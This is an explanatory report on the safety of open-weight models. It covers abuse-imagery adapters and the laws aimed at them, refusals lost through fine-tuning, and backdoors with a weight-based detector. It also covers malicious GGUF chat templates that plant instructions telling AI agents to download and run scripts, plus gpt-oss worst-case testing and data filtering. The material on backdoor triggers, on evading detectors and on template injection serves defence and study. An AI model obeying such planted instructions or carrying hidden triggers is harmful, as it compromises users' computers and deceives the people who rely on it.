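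Modified models are part of this problem. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025) analysed in detail 170 of 15,352 forum posts about AI. Most of the 170 discussed models that someone had trained further or customised. The sample included only posts about AI, so it does not show what share of offenders use such models.

Hubs have enforced their rules more strictly for models that depict minors than for those that depict adults. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on Civitai for photorealistic images of minors. They also report that Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models made for abuse imagery and was removing five to ten a month.

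Less obvious cases may remain. Wagner and Cetinic found that, of the adapters whose training captions they could read, 5.6% had captions with terms that usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors. Many makers use programs that write these captions automatically with a vocabulary from an anime site, so a term may come from the program and not reflect the maker's intention. Such a term would still be a good reason for a hub to look more closely at the adapter.

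Examining a model more closely is difficult because the obvious test, generating images, could itself be a crime. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) proposes a way to judge what a model has specialised in without generating any images. One experiment tried to separate Civitai adapters for adult sexual content from ordinary ones. Adult content is a sensible substitute for illegal material, but a method that works on it may not be as accurate for abuse imagery.

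### Laws against the tools

The older laws on intimate images punish people who share them. Newer laws also cover making them, and the most recent cover the software.

| Law | What it covers | In force | Does it reach someone who only shares an adapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating an intimate image without consent, or requesting one | Since 6 February 2026 | No |
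| UK, Crime and Policing Act 2026, intimate images | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a generator | Passed, start date unclear | Yes, if the adapter is for making such images |
| UK, Crime and Policing Act 2026, child abuse images | Adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a generator | Passed, start date unclear | Yes, and possession is also a crime |
| EU, amendment to the AI Act | AI systems designed for such images or without reasonable safeguards | From 2 December 2026 | Probably not |

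The law firm Wiggin explains in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* that the first of these offences applies to people who make or request images. It adds that the government brought the offence into force after a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on X.

The second is the most relevant to Civitai's former users. The section of the Act headed *Purported intimate image generators* applies to anyone who makes, adapts or supplies "a thing" for use as a generator of such images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says that the offence includes tools that "facilitate" the generation of images. A model adapter generates nothing by itself, but it does facilitate generation.

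The purpose of the adapter would probably decide most cases. If the uploader names the file as a tool for making pornography of a particular actress, a prosecutor has strong evidence. If the adapter only reproduces her face and the uploader calls it "Test model", the prosecutor would need other evidence, such as example images or messages. Someone who shares an adapter for ordinary portraits should be safe, even if a stranger later misuses it.

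The offence for child abuse images goes further because it covers possession. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, possessing a generator will be illegal, with a maximum sentence of five years. Under the law, a generator can be electronic information, so an adapter on a home computer can qualify. This offence is the only one of the four that applies to someone who merely downloaded such a file. Keeping an adapter for sexual images of an adult remains legal.

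Neither offence aimed at tools has a clear start date. Transformer wrote in June 2026 that the one on intimate images was still "pending implementation". The Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act takes effect from 29 June, but parts of the Act start at different times. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 what changes await further enactment* lists several parts that need further regulations.

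The EU ban applies to AI systems. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that it covers both the companies that develop these systems and the users who create intimate images of real people without consent. A Space that undresses people in photographs is clearly a system. Because an adapter is only a component and its uploader does not run anything, the ban probably does not cover a person who shares the file but makes no images. It could still cover whoever builds a working tool with that adapter.

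The British offence covers sharing more directly, but the police would first have to find the person who shared the file. The archivists used pseudonyms, and many may live outside the UK. Hugging Face is much easier to find, and a court might have to decide whether a hub "supplies" a file that it hosts for someone else, especially after a journalist has sent it the link.

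## Hidden faults and malicious code in shared model files

People who download an uncensored model or an adapter that reproduces an actress's likeness usually know roughly what they are getting, but a downloaded model can also have faults that its user doesn't know about. Fine-tuning may have unintentionally weakened its refusals. Someone may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The download may also include malicious code, which can do harm even if the weights are sound. Each problem needs its own check. A test of refusals will usually miss a backdoor, and a virus scanner can't detect weakened refusals or a backdoor.

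### Safety lost by accident

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in their own tests that even harmless training data can make a model refuse less often. If none of the new examples contains a refusal, nothing in the training preserves the model's earlier tendency to refuse.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured this effect in models published on Hugging Face. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four popular base models, each with 1 to 2 billion weights, and used keywords to cut the list to about 1,300. An AI model then scored each model card on whether it documented the task, the training method, the data and safety. The researchers reviewed the highest-scoring cards by hand and chose a varied set. They tested eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and four from the Qwen3-1.7B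 family, comparing each with the version that Meta or Alibaba had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

The models answered prompts from 15 public test sets. Each of the two safety scores in the table is the percentage of harmful requests that a model did not carry out, averaged over several test sets.

| Average score out of 100 | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with repair |
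|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: general safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama: safety against cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Llama: harmless requests accepted | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama: knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen: general safety | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen: safety against cyber misuse | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Qwen: harmless requests accepted | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
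| Qwen: knowledge and reasoning | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The eight Llama models lost 4.9 points of general safety on average, but not all of that loss was accidental. One model's maker had removed its refusals on purpose, and another model, the original pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, never had the later safety training. Without these two, the average loss is 3.3 points, most of it from a single model that lost 14.2 points.

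The Qwen models lost no general safety on average, but individual results varied widely. One made for programming lost 13.5 points, while one trained on harmful data lost only 2.7. A third gained 18.5 points, apparently because it refused more requests of every kind, including many more harmless ones. Nobody could have predicted these results from each model's purpose. Han and Takahashi also found that safety notes on model cards were a poor guide to the scores.

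The exact figures are uncertain because three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Three judges guessing at random between two labels would all agree 25% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, since the judges sometimes seem to have had more than two labels, but it suggests that many answers were very hard to classify. Han and Takahashi say that the scores indicate the direction of a change better than its size. The sample also has a disproportionate number of well-documented models, so it can't show how much safety the typical derivative on Hugging Face has lost.

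Their repair is a small adapter that strengthens a model's tendency to refuse. They make it once from the original model, in a minute or two on one processor, and can then load it with any model derived from that original, without further training. On the Llama models, it raised general safety by 8.5 points, to above the original level. But the repaired models still carried out about 40% of the harmful requests and recovered none of their lost knowledge. Across all four measures, the repair made up for 55% of the average loss in the Llama family and 36% in the Qwen family.

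The repair worked less well on larger models. In four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, general safety rose by 5.6 points, but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 points and the overall average fell slightly. The researchers tested the repair with fixed prompts from the same collections they had used to make it, so it is unclear how well it would resist someone who keeps rewording a request. Somebody could also misuse this kind of adapter to weaken refusals, and Han and Takahashi plan to review that risk before they publish theirs.

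### Adapters and the refusals of the base model

When an adapter is combined with a base model, either part can be the source of the refusals. If the developer trained the base model to refuse harmful requests, someone making an adapter for it doesn't need to teach refusals again. But most developers also publish a plain pretrained version whose matrices have the same shape, so the adapter will load with that version too. The combined model may then refuse almost nothing, because neither part has learned to refuse.

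In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) made adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law, using seven pretrained models that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. With ordinary adapters, the models complied with 69.8% of harmful prompts. With adapters trained on the same material plus examples of safe behaviour, they complied with 1.4%. The ordinary adapters had not removed any refusal training, since these models had none. But a clinic that downloads a medical adapter usually can't tell which kind it has without testing the combined model.

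Arazzi and colleagues also developed a repair method that converts an unsafe adapter into an approximation of its safe counterpart. It reduced compliance from about 70% to 13% while preserving 88% of the professional knowledge, and it worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public hub. Each base model needs its own converter, trained on pairs of safe and unsafe adapters, but adapter owners can then use it without any training data.

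Han and Takahashi apply one correction to every model in a family, but Arazzi and colleagues found that the correction for a medical adapter was almost unrelated to the one for a legal adapter. The models' starting points probably explain much of this disagreement. Most of Han and Takahashi's models descended from a base that already refused, so one correction could strengthen the refusals that remained, while Arazzi and colleagues had to supply refusals that had never existed. Even so, three of the eight Llama models did worse overall with the single correction than without it.

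### Backdoors and unknown triggers

Ordinary tests reveal weakened refusals, which affect many different requests, but they can miss a backdoor because it stays inactive until its trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and can score as well as a clean one. Li and colleagues describe triggers ranging from single words to long passages, as well as particular topics and changes of language.

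Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests. A test with 12,500 prompts, about as many as Han and Takahashi's full collection, has a 1.2% chance of including it. A tester would need about 693,000 prompts for a 50% chance. An application that handles 10 million requests would receive the trigger about ten times by accident, and the attacker knows the trigger and can use it at any time.

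The tester must also recognise the planted behaviour. Insults are easy to spot, but a subtle security flaw that the model adds to a program looks like an ordinary mistake.

However, planting a backdoor that works reliably isn't always easy. Li and colleagues retested published attacks under the same conditions and found that some that had worked on older models were less effective on newer ones. In earlier work on larger models, backdoors carried over from one language to another almost perfectly, but in models with 1 to 4 billion weights they failed completely. An attack's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

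### Detecting a backdoor from the weights

A detector that examines a model's weights can look for a backdoor without being given the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built one for adapters in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They reasoned that linking a trigger to a fixed response is a much simpler task than learning to write programs or answer questions, so a backdoor should have a simpler effect on the weights.

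Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 such patterns per matrix. The detector examines the adapter's changes to four matrices in one layer of the model and computes five statistics for each:

- the strength of the strongest pattern
- the overall size of the change
- the strongest pattern's share of the total strength
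- the entropy, which measures how evenly the strength is spread over the patterns
- the kurtosis, which is high if a few entries in the matrix are extreme

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the patterns' shares of the total strength, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

If 16 patterns are equally strong, each has 6.25% of the total strength and the entropy is 2.77. If one pattern has 50% and the other 15 divide the rest equally, the entropy falls to 2.05. The researchers expected poisoned adapters to look more like the second case.

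Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted a separate detector for each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using models with 2 to 3 billion weights and 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. When tested on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, each detector classified all of them correctly.

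No single statistic would have worked as well as the combination in every model family. Kurtosis alone ranked a poisoned Llama adapter above a clean one about 98% of the time, but the best single statistic for Qwen did so only 83% of the time. A detector made for one family therefore can't simply be reused for another.

As with the tests of lineage, a perfect score on a small collection doesn't guarantee a low error rate on a hub. Each test included only 50 clean adapters, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The researchers also made all the adapters themselves and used the same two types of trigger in the training and test sets, so an unfamiliar type of backdoor may be harder to detect.

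The choice of layer also matters. Layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07 on the researchers' combined measure of how well the two groups separate, which runs from 0 to 1. The researchers assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who does could try to train a poisoned adapter whose statistics look normal, though this might weaken the backdoor.

The method is most useful as a first filter. A hub could use it to screen new adapters without running any models, then examine the suspicious adapters more closely. It would not detect weakened refusals or malicious code elsewhere in the download.

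### Merging and quantisation

Merging an adapter into its base model keeps any backdoor at full strength, because the outputs stay the same, but makes it harder to detect. A tester who knows the base model can subtract its weights to recover the adapter's changes. This is difficult if the model card names the wrong base model or none. If someone has also rounded the merged weights to 4 bits, the difference includes a rounding error in almost every weight, which could hide the patterns that a detector measures.

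Averaging several models is less predictable. If one of two sibling models has a backdoor, averaging them halves the weight change that produced it. The trigger may still work, because a model's response doesn't weaken in proportion to the change in its weights. Li and colleagues list surviving a merge among attackers' aims, but that doesn't show how often attackers achieve it. Merging more models also raises the chance of including one with a backdoor. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a merge of eight would have about a 0.8% chance of including at least one.

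An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once somebody quantises it. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, demonstrated this for the types of quantisation used in GGUF files.

This is a serious problem because different people often make the original and the compressed copy. A researcher could test the original thoroughly and find nothing wrong, and a redistributor could then compress it in good faith and publish a harmful model. Rounding may damage an ordinary backdoor by chance, but an owner can't rely on that. The safest approach is to test the exact file that people will run, after every merge and conversion.

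### Malware in five uncensored models

Weights are numbers, and multiplying them can't steal a password, but a model usually comes with other material, such as settings, scripts and a chat template. The template is a small piece of code that arranges the user's messages and any standing instructions into the text the model receives. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, and the template runs every time the user sends a message.

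In November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün published a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). He found five malicious repositories, all offering uncensored models. Two contained a hidden Windows program. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, this program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. An altered template made the model begin each answer with a command, and the program ran only if the user carried out that command.

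The other three repositories contained no such program. Their templates held hidden instructions for AI agents, which can run commands on a user's computer. The instructions were to download and run a script. According to the Russian report, Düzgün could not establish what the script did. Like a backdoor, the instructions take effect only when the user's message contains certain words. A detector that reads only the weights would miss them because they are in the template.

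"Victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement, because it is based on 2,428 downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of these to the two models with the hidden program and says the earlier downloads lacked the altered template. Automated systems may have made some of the remaining downloads, and many users would not have run a strange command. The number of infected computers is unknown but probably much lower than 2,428.

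Five repositories out of 3.27 million is also a very small share. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) says the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, and the five are about one in 45,000 of these. The scan may have missed other malicious models, since it could find only the kinds of tampering it looked for. Still, an outside researcher could check every public model on the site because anyone can download them, whereas people who use a closed model have to trust its developer to check it.

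The hidden program was 11.47 MB, about 0.25% of the size of a model with 9 billion weights at 4 bits, so nobody would notice it from the file size. But the beginning of a GGUF file lists the position and size of every matrix, which shows where the weights should end. If the file continues well beyond that point, it contains something else. One of the two programs was compressed, which can hide it from a virus scanner that looks for familiar patterns, but not from this check.

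Düzgün published a free tool that looks for extra data and suspicious templates without running the model. It can also produce a clean copy with the same weights. The tool needs only the beginning and end of a file, so it can check models on Hugging Face without downloading them in full. If it read 20 MB from each GGUF repository, it would process about 4.5 TB of the 2,560 TB that the repositories contain.

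Templates are also easy to inspect because they are readable text. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, reported that about 2,600 of the more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had distinct templates. One person spending ten minutes on each could read all 2,600 in about eleven weeks. A hub could then compare new templates with the approved ones automatically and review only those that differ.

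### Changes after upload

The attacker behind the two models with the hidden program uploaded them and later changed their templates. The Japanese news site GIGAZINE dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November and the change to 26 November, up to 12 days later. Faisal dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November, which would make the longest delay four days. 黃, in the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, describes the original files as completely clean, but GIGAZINE and Düzgün, who examined the files himself, say that they already contained the program.

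According to that account, a check at upload could have found the program if it had looked for data after the weights, but it would have found nothing wrong with the templates. Düzgün's scan took place on 26 November, the day the templates changed, so a scan one day earlier would have missed the alteration. A hub therefore needs to check every new version of a file, and to recheck old files when researchers discover a new attack method.

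Even that would not have been enough in a case from May 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), somebody imitated an OpenAI model, copied its model card almost word for word and added a malicious script. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number. The security company HiddenLayer, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), reported that the script downloaded further malware from the internet. The attackers could therefore replace that malware without changing anything on Hugging Face. To catch this, a hub has to examine both the script and what it can download.

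Users can protect themselves from later changes to a model by keeping one version and refusing automatic updates. Someone who did this with the November models would never have received the altered template, though the inactive program would still have been on their computer.

Removing a malicious file from one site does not remove copies on others. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available that day on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. He identified it by its hash without downloading it, so Ollama could have blocked this copy automatically if hubs had shared the hashes of malicious files.

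### Safer formats and fixed versions

Some older model formats can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file, so just loading a model can harm the user. The German news site heise online describes models on Hugging Face that opened a connection through which an attacker could send commands to the user's computer.

Safetensors is a newer format that stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading them doesn't run any code. According to 黃, it also doesn't allow extra data at the end of the file, which would have ruled out the hiding place the November attacker used. But models in this format still need a chat template, usually in a separate file, and someone can tamper with that. A repository can also include a malicious script alongside safe weights, as in the May case. Safetensors also preserves the weights exactly, including any backdoor or loss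 of refusals.

Updating the software that loads models protects against known flaws. JFrog, a software security company, knew of only one case in which loading a GGUF model could run malicious code from its template, and it affected only versions of the program llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72. This finding is also a reason to doubt GIGAZINE's statement that the November malware ran as soon as an application loaded the new template. It fits better with the Russian report's explanation that the user had to run a command.

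Updating the software would not have stopped the November attacks, because they didn't depend on a flaw in it. The models with the hidden program needed a person to run a command, and the other three needed an AI agent with permission to run one. 黃 advises users never to copy such commands and to make their agents ask before running anything. Being asked gives users a chance to stop the attack, provided they read the command before approving it.

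## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance: testing what later owners can add

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a set of long questions about biological threats before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 0% because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained further and kept private scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. Someone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated what the model's next owner could do with it.

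A scan for backdoors or malware describes a file as it is, and so does an ordinary test of refusals. But the risk of releasing a model also depends on what other people can make from it. Let C(m) be how well a model m performs some harmful task, and let b be the most that a later owner can spend. The developer then needs to know

R(b) = the highest C(m′) among all derivatives m′ that cost at most b to make

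The released model belongs to this group because leaving it unchanged uses none of the budget. Its score is therefore a lower bound on R(b). If the developer makes a derivative and tests it, its score is another, usually better, lower bound. An upper bound requires an argument that nobody with the same budget could get a higher score, and no single test can establish that.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, tells developers to consider a range of possible variants, including those made by fine-tuning, merging, quantisation, inserting backdoors and distillation (training one model to imitate another). It also says developers need to run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which they train their own model toward harm before release. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the best documented example of such a test.

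### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, access to relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not afford to train a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million processor-hours. At $4 an hour, the price assumed earlier for testing the Hugging Face catalogue, a million dollars buys 250,000 hours, or 12% of the original training time. Few people who make uncensored models have a budget close to this.

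The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. They first made a version that almost never refused, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then made two specialised versions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. Comparing these with the first version helps to show whether a higher score comes from greater skill or from fewer refusals.

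OpenAI trained the biology version on specialist material with access to a web browser, because it had previously found that browsing raised scores on such tests. Some of the training covered mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model was furthest behind human experts.

The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the hardest, professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires a series of steps. The model could search the web, so they blocked sites that contained solutions.

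OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

### Biology and cybersecurity results

The further training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. Its results still depended on the kind of question.

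| Biology test | What it covers | Expert score | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54%, or 42% for the median expert | Below both |
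| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts |

The model knew a lot but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, which a novice in a laboratory would probably need help with. But all four tests are written, and most of their questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so the scores only indirectly measure how well the model could help.

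Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests, but in the model card, o3 ranks first on tacit knowledge. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the disagreement. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 in these tests and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

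The training made little difference in cybersecurity. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored within three percentage points of o3, but its improvement over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance. No model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues suggest several reasons. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to avoid these.

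An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker who uses a private computer to search public code for flaws can tolerate that many failures, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

### Outside review and the decision to release

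OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, because at least one existing model came close on most tests. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the conference version of the paper (Wallace, 2026), they replaced this statement with one saying that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

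OpenAI had shown an early draft to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some of these changes improved the tests considerably. For example, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures had never been online, so no model could have memorised them.

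METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, but METR's table lists eight because METR considers the ninth, a request for clear criteria for the High level, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

The missing thresholds weaken OpenAI's central comparison, which was that the fine-tuned model was generally below o3 and o3 was below High. Outsiders can't tell how far below High o3 was, or how much gpt-oss would have to improve to reach it. METR notes that o3 had already exceeded the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, so OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. The choice of baseline can also change the result. On the tacit knowledge test, every model beat the strong individual expert, but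 none beat the experts' most common answers.

METR also worked under restrictions. It signed a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved its report before publication, and its recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though it did remove a reference to the confidential draft. Nobody asked METR to judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its review is therefore good evidence that OpenAI ran a serious test, but not an independent endorsement of the release.

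### What the test assumes about later owners

The main reason to take the result seriously is that OpenAI is probably better at this kind of training than most people who download its models. If its specialists, with some of the best training software in the industry, could not make gpt-oss highly dangerous, an ordinary criminal group in 2025 was unlikely to succeed.

The gpt-oss study is weaker evidence about what a government laboratory, or anyone working a few years later, could do. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly, they used simple tools, and they did not try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. The model card says that the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds. Training methods and the software around models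 will also improve, and a later owner can apply them to the same gpt-oss weights.

METR also points out that OpenAI's simulated attacker starts from the released model, while a real attacker may start from a derivative, which OpenAI's threat model did not cover. For instance, a biology start-up could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. Anyone could then add a little harmful training to a model that the start-up had already made much more capable. In the formula above, b is one attacker's budget, but the total spent on a line of derivatives could be many times higher.

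OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models without fine-tuning those models, and on most tests it gave them no browser. This made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, so the conclusion that it added little risk is probably sound. But the other models may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested, in which case gpt-oss added little risk partly because the risk was already higher than anyone had measured.

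The comparison also depends on the date. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI concluded that they were competitive with gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss (the risk it added to what people could already do) had therefore fallen within weeks, although its weights were no safer.

A series of developers could each pass such a test while the total risk kept rising. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a dangerous task, and a score of 60 would alarm experts. If ten developers in turn release models that each score 2 points more than the last, each can truthfully say that its model added little, but the tenth model scores 60. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

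A comparison between models can quickly become outdated. In 2025, no model in OpenAI's test completed an attack on a simulated network without help. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on Google's browser in 12% of attempts. The tasks differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a developer that still used the 2025 models as its standard would be setting it far too low to judge absolute risk.

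### Filtering the training data

A worst-case test measures how dangerous the derivatives could become, but does nothing to prevent it. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to make a model harder to retrain. They removed hazardous material from the data before training so that the model would never learn it, whereas most safeguards train a finished model to hide or suppress knowledge it has already learned.

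The researchers first made a list of keywords related to dangerous biology, using 24,453 scientific documents as a guide. A program then searched hundreds of millions of training documents and let through any with fewer than two of the keywords. This cleared about 92% of the documents with very little computing. A small AI model could then identify which of the rest were hazardous. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, including biology texts labelled by experts. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the language model.

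The researchers tried the filter at two strengths. In the stronger version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the keywords caught, which was 8.4% of the main training data. In the weaker version, they used the second stage for the final part of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Both versions removed some harmless biology, because a document about vaccines may contain the same words as one about weapons.

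Deep Ignorance then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models given filtered data were trained more than once on a small part of the remaining documents to reach that total, so they had as much training as the others.

The researchers measured the missing knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, which avoids the most dangerous details. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So the researchers discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version that presents each answer separately, so that a model can't compare them.

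On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They did somewhat better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering them. The researchers found no clear loss in tests of unrelated knowledge, reading and common sense. For a developer, this makes filtering more attractive than a safeguard that makes the whole model less useful.

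### Resistance to further training

The researchers next trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. This attack ran for up to 10,000 training steps, each of which updated the weights once, and used 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted it better than models with other defences.

Earlier defences had lasted a much shorter time. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which testers undid them within several hundred steps or fewer. Bengio and colleagues reported in a November 2025 update that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a group of methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Reversal is probably this easy because these methods leave most of the knowledge in the weights and only make it harder to reach.

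*A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why such defences erode under continued training, makes clear what a successful one must achieve. An attacker wants a model that gives harmful answers and is still competent. Two numbers measure this. Harmful loss is low if the model finds harmful answers easy to predict, and capability loss is low if it still performs well on ordinary tasks. For a text of N tokens, a common way to compute such a loss is

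loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. If the model gives every token a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. If further training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. A defence works if it keeps the harmful loss high, or if the harmful loss can fall only when the capability loss rises and the model becomes useless. A test that stops after 100 steps may miss a defence that fails after 200, so a claim of tamper resistance means little without the number of steps.

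The filtered models also did not regain any hazardous knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on harmless encyclopedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing defence that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. This matters for the many owners who fine-tune a model for innocent reasons and could weaken its safeguards by accident.

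However, the attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at $4 per processor-hour. OpenAI's simulated attacker could afford more than 7,000 times as much computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to train for 100 steps could easily continue for thousands more.

They argue that data, not computing power, may be the attacker's main obstacle. The public questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. This is plausible, but the burden falls mostly on the first attacker. After one person has collected the data and retrained a model, others can copy the derivative for almost nothing. Filtering might therefore considerably delay the first dangerous derivative but do little to slow its spread.

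The experiment also doesn't show whether the method works on larger models. The study used small models that were not trained to hold conversations and were less capable than others of the same size. In their survey, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from a few examples, need much stricter filtering. Casper and O'Brien led both the survey and the Deep Ignorance study, so the survey's favourable view of filtering is not independent confirmation.

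### Hazardous information in the prompt

Filtering removes knowledge from the weights but not the ability to understand a text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. An owner who connects such a model to a search engine or a private collection of documents can therefore supply much of what the filter removed.

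This limit matters for gpt-oss because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in its biology version to removing refusals and giving it a web browser. Filtering would not prevent either. A model trained without information on dangerous biology could still look for it online, and removing its refusals would let it discuss what it found.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information with a search engine may not gain much from the model. This is true for simple facts, but less so for a long technical paper that a novice couldn't follow alone. A model that explains the paper and answers questions could provide real help even if it had no prior knowledge of the subject. The amount of help would depend on the model's general scientific ability, which developers want to keep.

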